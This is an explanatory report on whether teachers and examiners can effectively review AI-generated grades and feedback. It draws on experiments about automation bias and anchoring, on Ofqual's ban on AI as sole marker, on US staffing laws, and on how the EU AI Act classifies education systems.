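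One participant, who looked for undeserved points, felt bad about taking them away ("I screwed them up"). Another, who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, found the work meaningful. But a reviewer who corrects only harsh grades leaves undeserved points in place, and students rarely report those.

The groups then designed interfaces on paper. All four wanted to sort or group the answers, and they asked for confidence scores, explanations and highlighting of the passages that determined a grade. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, because deciding on every answer drew them back into grading. The groups also asked for social features, including a "Board of Shame" for odd answers and a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like AI could make reviewers more biased.

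It's hard to know which of these features would help. Removing the accept button might make the job more bearable, but it would also remove the record of which answers a person has read. Explanations could expose a bad grade or make it more convincing. The AEA RCT Registry's *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025) describes an experiment on whether explanations change how teachers use suggested grades.

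Faas and colleagues didn't count how many wrong grades the participants found, so the workshops are good evidence of what reviewers dislike but don't show which methods help them find errors. The method reviewers disliked most, grading the answer themselves before comparing their grade with the AI's, may well be the safest.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Faas and colleagues use a definition from Sterz and colleagues (2024), who argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if it meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to a teacher who reviews AI feedback.

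| Condition | What the teacher needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to stop or change a comment | The pupil has already read it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise an error and deal with it | The screen shows the comment without the work |
| Self-control | Attention, and control over their own actions | It's the hundredth comment of the evening |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to do the job properly | They only want to clear the queue |

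Suppose Tom's teacher has a tool that shows each AI comment with an approve button and an edit box, but doesn't show the drawing. The comment on Tom's work is "Your particles are nicely spaced. Now add arrows to show where they go." The teacher is rested, conscientious and able to block any comment, which satisfies three of the conditions. But Tom has already drawn the arrows. The teacher can't see them, and the wording of such comments gives almost no sign that they are wrong.

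This teacher can still remove bad physics, an unkind tone or a hint that gives the answer away, but can't reliably find a statement that doesn't match the drawing, even by trying harder. Putting the drawing next to the comment would help if the teacher also had time to look at it.

Summaries create a similar problem. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade et al., 2025) describes a Washington State pilot in which teachers rated more than 140 AI summaries of students' conversations with a chatbot. The teachers found 90% of the summaries easy to understand, but only about two thirds fully accurate. A busy teacher who read only the summaries would have found many of the inaccurate ones clear.

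The four conditions help identify arrangements that can't work, but they're less useful for comparing arrangements that might, because they don't specify how much knowledge or attention is enough. For example, a teacher who looks at the drawing for two seconds has some access to the evidence but may still miss the arrows.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Three biases can affect even a reviewer who has all the necessary information. Automation bias is trusting the machine too readily. Anchoring is staying too close to the first number one sees, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. Confirmation bias is favouring information that fits what one already believes.

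An AI model might give 10 out of 20 to an essay that deserves 14. One teacher raises the mark only to 12 because they started from 10. Another leaves it at 10 because the software is usually right. A third reads the whole essay but mostly notices weaknesses that would justify a 10. Warning teachers that AI makes mistakes might help the second teacher, but hiding the model's mark until teachers have chosen their own would probably help all three.

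Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that an AI model was right most of the time but not always. In the first of two experiments, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions with two possible answers, 75% of which GPT-4 got right. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, discussed the question with the model, and estimated again. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers.

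Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. If a model is right three quarters of the time, for example, a drop of 3 percentage points in people's accuracy on the questions it gets right would cancel out a gain of 9 points on the questions it gets wrong.

In the second experiment, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also got the model's advice on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is worrying because schools usually tell people to look things up when they use AI output.

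Teachers should do better than these participants, who mostly lacked specialist knowledge of the questions. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment, they found that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. They also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either.

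A teacher's review is therefore most likely to help where the teacher alone would do better than the model. This might be the case when reading a pupil's faint pencil or knowing what the class covered last week. Review is less likely to help when the teacher is checking a long piece of algebra at the end of the day, especially with the models of late 2026.

Scepticism about AI also seems to help. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-suggested labels. Those with more negative attitudes to AI overlooked fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also changed more correct labels. More than half of the participants hadn't answered the questions about attitudes, so this is only weak support for choosing sceptical staff to do the checking.

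### Teachers and deliberately wrong scores

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) report the most direct test with teachers. They showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, and randomly labelled the score as coming from a person or from AI. The experts could then revise it. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports more than 1,300 participants, all teachers in Greece.

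The main measure was the "grading fairness gap", roughly how far the revised mark still was from a fair one. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the original score was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger with the AI label.

The design separates automation bias from anchoring fairly well. Every teacher saw a wrong score, so anchoring could affect both groups, and only the label differed. But the 22% is a relative figure, so its importance depends on how much teachers correct wrong scores overall. Suppose the work deserves 14 and the wrong score is 8. If teachers raise a colleague's 8 to 12, the remaining gap is 2 marks. A gap 22% larger is about 2.4 marks, so they would raise the AI's 8 to about 11.6. In this invented example, the AI label lowers the pupil's final score by less than half a mark, while the incomplete correction that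 happens under either label lowers it by 2.

Experiments like this are rare. One of the researchers complains in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". Goulas and colleagues tested scores, but there seems to be no comparable experiment in which teachers review written comments with known errors. Researchers have therefore barely measured how well teacher review protects pupils from wrong feedback.

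AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* describes a further experiment that could at least show how far AI pulls teachers away from the marks they would have given alone. A third of the teachers mark a handwritten script without AI, another third have an ordinary chatbot, and the rest have an assistant that the researchers have set up to be either fair or harsh.

### What approval rates can't show

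*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI drafts that 117 teachers had reviewed during everyday use of Tutoria, a feedback platform for short written answers. Teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, close to the rate among the Eedi tutors. About half of the teachers never edited a draft, while the most active tenth edited roughly two thirds or more of theirs.

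Half of the teachers edited no drafts, possibly because they reviewed so few rather than because they were rubber-stamping. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few must have reviewed very many and most only a handful. If every draft had the same 22% chance of being edited, a teacher with three drafts would have a 47% chance of editing none.

Teachers on Tutoria also tagged each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the model wrote its comment, so they had already made the hardest judgement. A high approval rate means something different when the model decides by itself whether the work is right.

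Most edits made the comments shorter, and teachers tended to replace long explanations with brief corrections. The drafts they edited averaged 48 words before editing, compared with 42 for those they left alone. Some changes were more substantial. One draft congratulated a student on an answer that the teacher called "very generic and incomplete". Another teacher kept the verdict that an answer was correct but added a warning about plagiarism.

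A program given only the AI's wording could predict moderately well which drafts teachers would edit (an AUC of 0.75, though with a wide margin of error). In the study of particle drawings, wording was nearly useless for predicting which comments were wrong. The tasks were very different, but teachers may often react to length and style, which they can see at a glance, and miss errors they could find only by returning to the student's work.

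The economics trial in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* provides a rough upper limit on the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. The AI judged whether each essay met each item in the marking criteria, and teaching assistants changed 11.3% of its judgements. Separately, an expert checked 60 essays and agreed with the same kind of AI judgement 84.6% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 15.4%. If every change the assistants made was a correction, they caught about 73% of the errors (11.3 of every 15.4), and otherwise they caught fewer. The limit is rough because the expert checked a separate sample and another expert might have disagreed with some of the first expert's verdicts.

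The assistants said they made their own judgement before looking at the AI's. They preferred an AI that was too strict to one that was too lenient, because they found it easier to dismiss a false alarm than to find a mistake the AI had accepted. One of them said of a lenient AI, "I might skip over something."

Assistants changed 4.7 AI judgements per first draft in the first assignment, but only 0.7 in the second. The researchers credit clearer marking criteria, which is plausible, but the number would also have fallen if the assistants had come to trust the AI and started checking less.

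A school could measure how well its teachers check AI feedback by planting errors. A colleague might add 20 comments with known mistakes to a teacher's queue, next to the relevant work, and remove any that the teacher approves so that pupils never see them. If the teacher caught 16, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% range from about 56% to 94%. Repeating the test each term would narrow the range. Teachers who knew about the test might check more carefully than usual, but few schools would object to that.

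### What students ask of their teachers

Students have their own reasons for wanting a teacher involved. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how 19 teachers in the Washington pilot used an AI grading tool called Colleague AI. Teachers could let students see the AI's feedback immediately and revise their work, then review it and return their own comments and grades.

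Thirteen teachers completed a survey on the results. When each teacher counted equally, 57% of the responses described the feedback as clear and useful, 24% as vague or unhelpful, and 18% as incorrect or misleading. Teachers trusted the scores less than the comments. In a marine biology class, the tool marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10, although the teacher had set the assessment at 10 points.

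Students noticed such problems. An English teacher's students questioned a grade's accuracy because the comments were so positive and the score so low. Teachers explained the scores, changed them or rewrote the comments, and many saw this as a valuable part of their job.

A science teacher asked students whether AI could grade all their work, and they all said no. The teacher admitted that the AI's feedback seemed better than their own, but said of the students, "They want me to see their jokes and emotions." These students wanted their teacher to read what they had written more than they wanted protection from errors.

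A reviewed comment may not satisfy that wish. One teacher pasted the AI's feedback into a chatbot and asked for a paragraph "in teacher voice". The advice might have been good, but it would sound as though the teacher had written it even if the teacher hadn't read the work closely.

The evidence from this pilot is limited because the teachers were paid volunteers, the researchers heard about students only through the teachers, and some of the authors worked for the company behind the tool. Still, students had little reason to tell their teachers that they wanted slower feedback, and the English teacher's students usually waited two or three weeks for feedback.

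### Copeland's argument and the 85,000 words

Richard Copeland, a quality assurance manager at Hult International Business School in London, makes the students' case more generally in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (2026). He argues that feedback is one of the main ways students get an instructor's expertise applied to their own work. If AI drafts the feedback and the instructor barely engages with it, students lose part of what they came to university for, even if everything in the draft is true.

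Copeland also acknowledges why instructors are tempted. For a single assignment, an instructor with 50 students who each submit a 1,500-word essay has to read 75,000 words, and giving each student 200 words of feedback means writing 10,000. The table shows the estimated time, assuming an instructor reads 250 words a minute and writes 20.

| What the instructor does | Reading essays | Feedback | Total |
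|---|---|---|---|
| Writes all the feedback | 5 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Reads each essay and the AI's draft | 5 hours | 40 minutes, plus edits | 5 hours 40 minutes, plus edits |
| Reads only the AI's drafts | None | 40 minutes, plus edits | 40 minutes, plus edits |

Copeland's objection applies most clearly to the last row, where the saving is also largest. An instructor who hasn't read the essay can't add much expertise to the comment, and is in the same position as the teacher who can't see Tom's drawing.

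The approach in the middle row may not save time, although it looks like a reasonable compromise. In the economics trial, assistants with AI suggestions took about as long as those without. They probably spent some of that time on fuller feedback, since their students received an average of 286 words per essay instead of 157. An instructor who starts from a draft may also approve an adequate comment without thinking of the better one they would have written.

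However, Copeland's argument compares AI drafts with feedback from an instructor who has time to think. By the fortieth essay, many instructors' comments probably contain little of their expertise either. An instructor could let AI draft the routine points and write 50 words of their own about each essay. Under the same assumptions, this would take about two more hours, and every student would get some feedback from the instructor.

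### Reasons for review that don't depend on errors

If a model never made mistakes, there would be much less reason for a teacher to approve every comment, but some reasons for involving a teacher would remain.

One reason for people to check AI marking is accountability. The University of Southampton's *GenAI-assisted marking* tells staff that they must stay accountable for their marks and feedback, and that someone should therefore check or moderate all AI marking. The guidance also warns that AI makes mistakes, but accountability would matter even if it didn't. A student who gets 58 is entitled to ask why, and somebody has to be able to explain the mark and change it. For homework comments, it may be enough for a teacher to take responsibility for the tool and respond when a pupil has a question.

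Teachers may also know that a pupil has been ill, gives up after long criticism or has finally used a method that took weeks to learn. A comment can be accurate about the pupil's work and still be the wrong one to give that day. In *Supporting Responsive Teaching with GenAI-Powered Formative Assessment*, a 2026 conference poster, teachers who looked at AI feedback on drawings of energy transformation wanted to adapt it to their goals and classes. Better prompts could include some of this context, but teachers often can't write it all down, and they might not want to give a company details of a pupil's illness.

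Teachers also learn from the work they mark. A teacher marking thirty drawings of evaporation may find that half the class thinks the water turns into air, and can adjust the next lesson. Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* reports a paper's warning that educators' skill at writing feedback could stagnate if they hand the task over. Teachers who no longer write comments may also become worse at recognising bad ones, which would eventually weaken error-checking.

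These reasons favour having teachers read pupils' work, talk to pupils about it and write some of the comments. None of them requires a teacher to approve every message before a pupil sees it. A teacher who spends an hour clicking through AI comments without opening the drawings isn't reading the work, talking to pupils or writing comments, and probably misses most of the false absences too.

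## Rules requiring a human marker or teacher in England and US states

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, doesn't let AI alone decide a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates, such as GCSEs and A levels. California and Illinois require a qualified person to teach each community college course. None of these rules requires a teacher to read an AI comment on homework before the pupil does.

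### Ofqual's rule from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations (the exam boards and other bodies that issue qualifications) to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. One of them, Gateway Qualifications, reported this the same month in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023) and added that the rule also covers assessments that colleges mark themselves.

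Ofqual later explained its reasons in an April 2024 policy paper, where it called its approach precautionary (Ofqual, 2024). About 240 awarding organisations issue around 11 million certificates a year in England, and employers and universities rely on the results. Ofqual therefore wanted more evidence before allowing an untested technology to be used in the highest-stakes decisions.

In a January 2026 working paper, Williamson keeps the rule but considers what it would take to relax it. She accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking in high-stakes exams, given the right conditions and safeguards. She also describes the ban slightly more broadly, as applying to AI used as a "sole or primary marker".

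Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 but kept the ban. Its announcement, reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, states that "our regulatory approach remains the same". The emphasis changed, however. Ofqual's web page for the policy used to open with the arrival of generative AI in 2023 and the new risks it brought to coursework. Ofqual now also mentions efficiency, productivity and growth there, and promises to keep the rules proportionate. The five objectives are still fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation.

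Since then, Ofqual has been more concerned with students' use of AI. Its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent on 18 November, covers wearable devices in exam halls and coursework that students may not have written themselves, but doesn't mention AI marking.

### What counts as a person, and what counts as AI

The legal basis for the rule is Ofqual's definition of an assessor. *Section J*, the part of Ofqual's rulebook that defines terms, describes an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and who uses criteria to judge a student's attainment. Gateway Qualifications concludes that AI can't be an assessor because it isn't a person.

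The definition is less decisive than it seems, because Section J also states that "person" includes companies and other bodies unless the context suggests otherwise. An exam board that ran a model could therefore try to argue that the board itself was the assessor. The argument would probably fail, since Ofqual's policy refers to human judgement and Ofqual interprets its own rules. But Ofqual's reasons for wanting a human justify the ban better than the word "person" does.

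The rule also doesn't require a person to look at every answer. For example, a computer can mark multiple-choice questions from a key in which experts have already judged which answers are correct. Ofqual doesn't count this as AI if human experts have clearly set the marking rules and the system can't go beyond them.

Essay-scoring engines like the one in Massachusetts are harder to classify. Once trained, an engine may apply the same calculation to every essay, as a fixed key does, but it learned that calculation from human scores rather than from a marking rule written by an expert. Ofqual would probably treat such an engine as AI. Williamson's paper discusses these engines alongside general-purpose models, but the 2024 policy doesn't mention them.

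### Which objections a better model could remove

Ofqual's policy gives three reasons for the ban: marking requires human judgement, models may be biased or inaccurate, and it isn't clear how they arrive at a mark. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, has since added that appeals would be hard to run.

Better models could help most with bias and inaccuracy. *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports a speech in which Bauckham said that AI marking "makes mistakes, it hallucinates, and it reflects biases". He also warned that AI can depart from the rules people set, particularly in cases nobody anticipated. These are claims about performance, so an exam board can test them, and each new model may do better than the last. However, high average performance wouldn't be enough. Williamson cites studies in which AI marked some demographic groups less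 well than others, so a board would have to report results for each group and for unusual answers.

Lack of transparency is a harder problem because a more accurate model isn't necessarily easier to explain. In an article for Tes, Ofqual says that even the experts who design these systems can't readily explain why a particular answer gets a particular mark. Some tools highlight the words that most influenced a mark, but Williamson warns that this can be misleading.

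Students may not need that kind of explanation, though. A student who asks why an answer got 4 out of 6 mostly wants to know which points in the mark scheme it missed. A model can list those points, and an examiner can check the list against the answer without knowing how the model reached 4. Human examiners can't fully describe their own thinking either. But a list of missed points wouldn't show whether the model gives longer answers an extra mark, so the exam board still has to study many scripts to find out what influences the marks. A better model could therefore satisfy most students who ask about their marks without removing the regulator's objection.

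The objection about appeals is partly about money and staff. According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Bauckham told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a mark. He said the current system, in which a student can request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. If AI marked 100,000 scripts and students requested human review of 10% of them, the board would need enough examiners to mark 10,000 scripts within a few weeks, despite having had no other marking for them that year. A more accurate model would reduce successful appeals, but students might still request a review because no person had read their work. Williamson also lists the loss of marking expertise as a risk of reducing human marking, and appeal reviewers need that expertise.

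No improvement in AI can satisfy the requirement for human judgement. Only Ofqual can remove the requirement, and its policy allows for changes to the rules. If models became more accurate and fairer than examiners, and boards could handle appeals well, keeping the requirement would mean accepting more wrong marks so that a person remained responsible for each one. Some students would probably accept this, but those with the wrong marks might not. Bauckham says "we must remain in charge", a view that more accurate marking wouldn't refute. The choice is mostly hypothetical for now because evidence on AI's accuracy and fairness in marking English exams is still lacking.

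### What "sole" allows

Ofqual most encourages using AI for quality assurance, in which examiners mark the work and AI looks for marks that may be wrong. Tes reported in 2024 that the exam board AQA would use GCSE and A-level data to test how closely AI marks matched those of senior markers. Ofqual also considers AI promising for training markers, and Williamson mentions using it to pick out unusual answers. She points out that quality assurance needs less evidence than sole marking because the AI has less influence on the result.

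The rule is much less clear about a person who only confirms the AI's mark. Suppose an examiner sees 60 answers with suggested marks and approves them all in five minutes. Formally, AI was not the sole marker, but the examiner spent an average of five seconds on each answer. Section J describes an assessor as someone who uses criteria to make judgements, so by that definition the examiner probably hasn't marked the work. It is unclear how Ofqual would find out, because the record would show 60 approvals whether or not the examiner had judged each answer.

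Schools and colleges have a clearer rule for the work they mark themselves. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards, lets teachers use AI to help with marking. However, a person must review all of the work in full, not just a sample, and decide the mark "regardless of the outcomes of an AI tool".

The table applies these rules to some common arrangements. The answers for doubtful cases and for AI that marks first are interpretations, since Ofqual hasn't explicitly ruled on either.

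| Arrangement | Position in England |
|---|---|
| A computer marks multiple-choice answers from a key | Allowed, and Ofqual doesn't call it AI |
| AI marks everything and nobody checks | Not allowed |
| AI marks everything and people check doubtful cases | Probably not allowed, because AI is the sole marker of the rest |
| AI suggests a mark, then a teacher reads all the work and decides | Allowed for work that schools mark, if the school permits it |
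| AI suggests a mark, then an exam board's examiner confirms it | Unclear, and doubtful if AI counts as the primary marker |
| An examiner marks the work and AI looks for possible mistakes | Allowed and encouraged |

A teacher who follows the JCQ guidance may still not be judging independently. Teachers in the Greek experiment corrected harsh scores less fully when the scores were labelled as AI-generated. The guidance tells teachers to decide the mark themselves, but it does not tell them to do so before they see the AI's suggestion. Adding that instruction would take teachers little extra time, because they have to read all the work anyway.

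Requiring a person to read every submission in full would also leave little time for AI to save. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence*, the awarding organisation's guidance for colleges that mark its qualifications, sets this requirement for feedback as well as marks, and concedes that it reduces some of the benefit of using AI. Colleges must also explain their use of AI to students and let them complain if they think it has led to an unfair result.

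### The industry's reply

Companies and awarding organisations that want to use more AI reasonably object to judging it against perfect marking. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a professional body for digital assessment, points out that human marking isn't perfectly consistent either. Examiners get tired and drift from the agreed standard, which is why boards use double marking and moderation. The association argues that regulators should ask whether AI makes the whole process more accurate and fairer, not whether AI is perfect.

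Ofqual's definition of reliability, in Section J of its rulebook, lists inconsistent marking by human assessors among the things that reduce it. The definition also says reliability is necessary for validity, but that doesn't make it sufficient. A model can be more consistent than any examiner and still mark the wrong thing.

Consistency helps when a model makes the same error on every script. English exam boards set grade boundaries after marking, so if a model took two marks off every script, the boards could lower the boundaries by two and nobody's grade would change. A human examiner who is two marks too strict with 300 scripts does more harm, because the boundaries won't move for those 300 students. But if the model takes two marks off only the 5% of scripts with faint handwriting, the average falls by just 0.1. The boundaries barely move, and those students lose two marks in every exam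 the model marks.

The association also describes a project in which AI marks agreed with a moderated benchmark more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of answers. The system sent answers to people when its confidence was low and kept a record of each decision. The result is promising, but the association doesn't report whether the 91% includes the answers that people marked. If agreement is 91% per answer and disagreements are independent, only 39% of students who answer ten questions would get the benchmark mark on all ten. Human examiners might do no better, but the association doesn't report how often two examiners would have agreed on the same answers.

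Williamson's paper, published six months earlier, answers most of this. Her warnings about confidence measures and agreement with human marks apply to this project. The project's record of decisions would help an appeals panel see what happened, but not why the model gave a mark.

She also distinguishes between several aims for an AI marker, which the association's reply treats as one. A system meant to predict the marks people would give needs evidence that it does so. One meant to improve on human marking can't be judged only by how closely it matches human marks, because every correction of a human mistake would count as a disagreement. If human inconsistency is the reason for using AI, a board needs a better standard than ordinary marks, such as marks agreed on by several senior examiners. The project's moderated benchmark may have been such a standard.

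An exam board that wants Ofqual to relax the rule could have senior examiners mark a random sample of the answers the AI marked with high confidence, without seeing the AI's marks. The board could then report disagreements by question type and student group. This is most realistic for a qualification that uses similar questions every year, because the board can spread the cost over many exams. Williamson makes the same point about where AI marking is likely to be viable. An A-level history paper with new essay questions each summer would be much harder to start with.

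Some other countries may not wait for that evidence. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* notes that some want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. RM has a commercial interest in this trend because it sells assessment software and is adding AI marking to its platform, but its customers' exams could eventually provide data that England lacks.

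### Human instructors in California and Illinois

US states have been more willing than England to let machines score tests. Massachusetts, Texas and New Jersey all let an automated scoring engine give many pupils' answers their only score. If Ofqual's rule applied there and covered those engines, people would have to mark all of those answers.

California and Illinois have instead passed laws about who teaches community college courses. California's Assembly Bill 2370, passed in 2024, requires the instructor of record, who is officially responsible for the course, to be a human who meets the state's minimum qualifications for faculty. Illinois's House Bill 1859, passed in 2025, also requires a qualified person to teach each course, and it prevents colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction in place of a faculty member. Instructors can still use AI to support their teaching.

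Suppose a qualified instructor in Illinois gives a weekly lecture, while an AI tutor answers all the students' questions and comments on every draft. The college probably complies because AI isn't the only source of instruction, even if most students never get a comment from the instructor. In California, the main question would be whether the instructor of record is a qualified person. The two states' laws prevent a college from running a course with no teacher, but neither requires that teacher to check each AI message.

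These rules also wouldn't have prevented the problems in the studies of AI tutoring. The Maryland courses in which students with an AI assistant got lower grades all had human instructors. A staffing law can still help, because a student who gets a baffling comment from the AI has a qualified person to ask about it.

### Homework, practice and mock exams

None of these rules cover everyday formative feedback. Ofqual's conditions apply to regulated qualifications, and the two American laws apply to community college courses. Under Ofqual's rules, an English school can therefore let a model comment on homework, drawings or practice essays without a teacher's review. But if the model comments on coursework that counts towards an NCFE qualification, an assessor has to check the comment against the student's work.

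This is a sensible limit if the aim is to protect certificates. A wrong comment on homework doesn't directly change anyone's grade, and requiring review of every comment would rule out most AI tutoring. But the limit is based on the legal status of the work, which doesn't always reflect what depends on it. For example, a school might let AI mark its mock exams because they don't count towards a qualification, then use the marks to predict students' A-level grades for university applications. Marks that no person has checked could then affect which universities make a student an offer, and the school wouldn't have broken Ofqual's rule on sole markers.

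## The EU AI Act and AI that evaluates learning

England's rules don't cover mock exams, even when a school uses the marks to predict grades. The EU's AI Act probably would cover that use. It classifies an AI system by its purpose, and a system that evaluates what students have learned can count as "high-risk", but the European Commission's draft guidelines leave most AI tutoring and formative feedback out of that category. For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight but doesn't require a person to check every output. These duties don't start until 2 December 2027.

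### How the Act classifies a system

A high-risk system is legal, but the company that supplies it (the provider) must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The school or exam board that uses it (the deployer) also has duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 56* page, the Act includes education because such systems may determine the course of a person's education and career, and therefore their ability to earn a living.

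Classifying an education system takes four steps:

1. Identify its intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page explains that the provider specifies this.
2. Compare the purpose with the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 3, which Limante (2026) quotes in *AI in Education*, lists four for education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing which level of education suits someone, and detecting cheating in tests.
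3. If the purpose is on the list, check whether one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3) applies.
4. Check whether the system profiles people. If it does, it can't use the exemptions.

The exemptions cover systems that don't materially influence a decision. The table gives an education example of each exemption from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

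| Exemption | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Averaging a student's grades with fixed weights |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording |
| Detecting departures from earlier decisions | Flagging a teacher who suddenly gives similar work much lower grades |
| Preparing for an assessment | Suggesting questions a teacher could use to find out whether a student is ready for a course |

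The system doesn't mark a student's work in any of these examples. The third is less clear-cut than it looks, though, because a system has to evaluate two pieces of work to some extent to tell that they are similar.

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance or likely behaviour. In its draft, the Commission expects systems on the education list to do this often. A program that estimates a student's ability from their answers almost certainly does. Profiling only removes the exemptions, so it doesn't make a system high-risk if its purpose isn't on the list.

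Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, they still have to document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. A school that buys an "exempt" marking tool could reasonably ask to see it too.

### Grades on one side, feedback on the other

The second use on the education list matters most for tutoring and assessment. It covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". On a plain reading, that describes an AI tutor that works out what a pupil knows and then chooses the next exercise.

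The Commission's draft, published on 19 May 2026, is narrower. It separates formative evaluation from summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a course. Only systems that contribute to a summative result are high-risk under this point. The table shows how the draft classifies some of its examples, including one from the separate point on levels of education.

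| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests, quizzes or exams that count towards a final result | Yes |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that a teacher uses when deciding grades | Yes |
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class for a new student | Yes |
| Adjusts the difficulty of course materials to a student's performance | No |
| Corrects a student's pronunciation, with no effect on grades | No |
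| Tracks students' progress and gives teachers insights | No |
| Corrects mistakes in a language app that students choose to use and that leads to no recognised certificate | No |

The end-of-unit reports fall under the rules because the teacher also uses them to decide grades. Under the draft, they support formative evaluation, but this use makes them part of a summative one as well. The progress tracker in the sixth row could produce almost the same report and stay outside the rules.

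The narrow reading, that the Act covers only summative results, is defensible. In EU education policy, "learning outcomes" usually means what a learner knows and can do on completing a course or other period of learning. Summative results can also steer learning, as when an end-of-year exam decides which class a pupil joins, so the Act's words about steering still mean something under this reading.

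Part of the case against it comes from the draft itself. Two paragraphs before limiting the rule to summative assessment, the draft lists recommending remedial modules and adaptive learning resources among the possible uses of an evaluation of learning outcomes. It also discusses systems that choose a student's next "course, programme, or training module" under the separate point on levels of education. A course is clearly different from an exercise, but a short module could count as either.

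A string of formative decisions can also have a summative effect. Suppose a maths course has 30 units, one per week. An AI tutor misreads a pupil's work and makes them repeat every fifth unit, so five units take six weeks. After 30 weeks, the pupil goes into the exam without having studied the last five units, even though no one has moved them to a lower class or given them a lower grade.

These questions may not have a firm answer for years. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ended on 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk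 Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The education provisions were causing confusion before the draft. The AI Accountability Lab focused on them in its response to an earlier consultation, *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025), and asked the Commission to clarify undefined terms and uncertain scope.

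### Adding a reviewer doesn't change the category

A provider can't avoid the high-risk category by having a teacher approve everything. According to the Commission's draft, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and oversight is a duty for systems that are already high-risk. The type of involvement matters only as evidence for an exemption, such as evidence that a person finished the assessment before the AI received it.

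This is sensible because a suggested mark can affect the result even when a teacher makes the final decision, as in the Greek experiment. Similarly, under the draft, systems that recommend or evaluate something in a specific case can't count as merely preparatory, because the recommendation plays a decisive role.

The order of work may matter more. The exemption for detecting departures from earlier patterns can apply to software that compares teachers' marks with those patterns, but only if the teachers mark first and the software doesn't propose its own assessment.

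That condition could exclude OpRaise's idea of having a model mark every university essay as a check on the human marker, because the model's mark is a new assessment of the essay even if nobody uses it as the grade. A provider could argue that the model only checks finished human work, but would also have to show that producing a mark for each student isn't profiling. So this useful safeguard against human error might have to meet all the high-risk duties, while a cruder check on teachers' grading patterns might be exempt from them.

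### An essay grader, a tutor and a chatbot

An AI essay grader is the easiest to classify. If it is meant for essays that count towards a final grade, its purpose is to evaluate learning outcomes, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring as an example of high-risk use. No exemption applies, because the system assesses each essay, and evaluating a student's performance is probably profiling, which would rule out an exemption anyway. The system remains high-risk even if a teacher confirms every mark.

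The same software would probably fall outside the high-risk category if the provider intended it only for practice essays. The classification is less clear if a teacher uses practice marks to settle a borderline grade, or a school uses them to predict results for university applications. The draft's example of end-of-unit reports suggests that both uses are high-risk.

The tutor is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose it detects that a pupil has added the denominators of two fractions and offers an easier exercise on the same topic. The Commission's draft puts this outside the high-risk category because the tutor adapts the work without deciding a grade. If the tutor instead moved the pupil to a lower-level course, it would probably be high-risk as a system that assesses the appropriate level of education. It would also be high-risk if the school used the tutor's estimate of the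 pupil's ability in a final grade.

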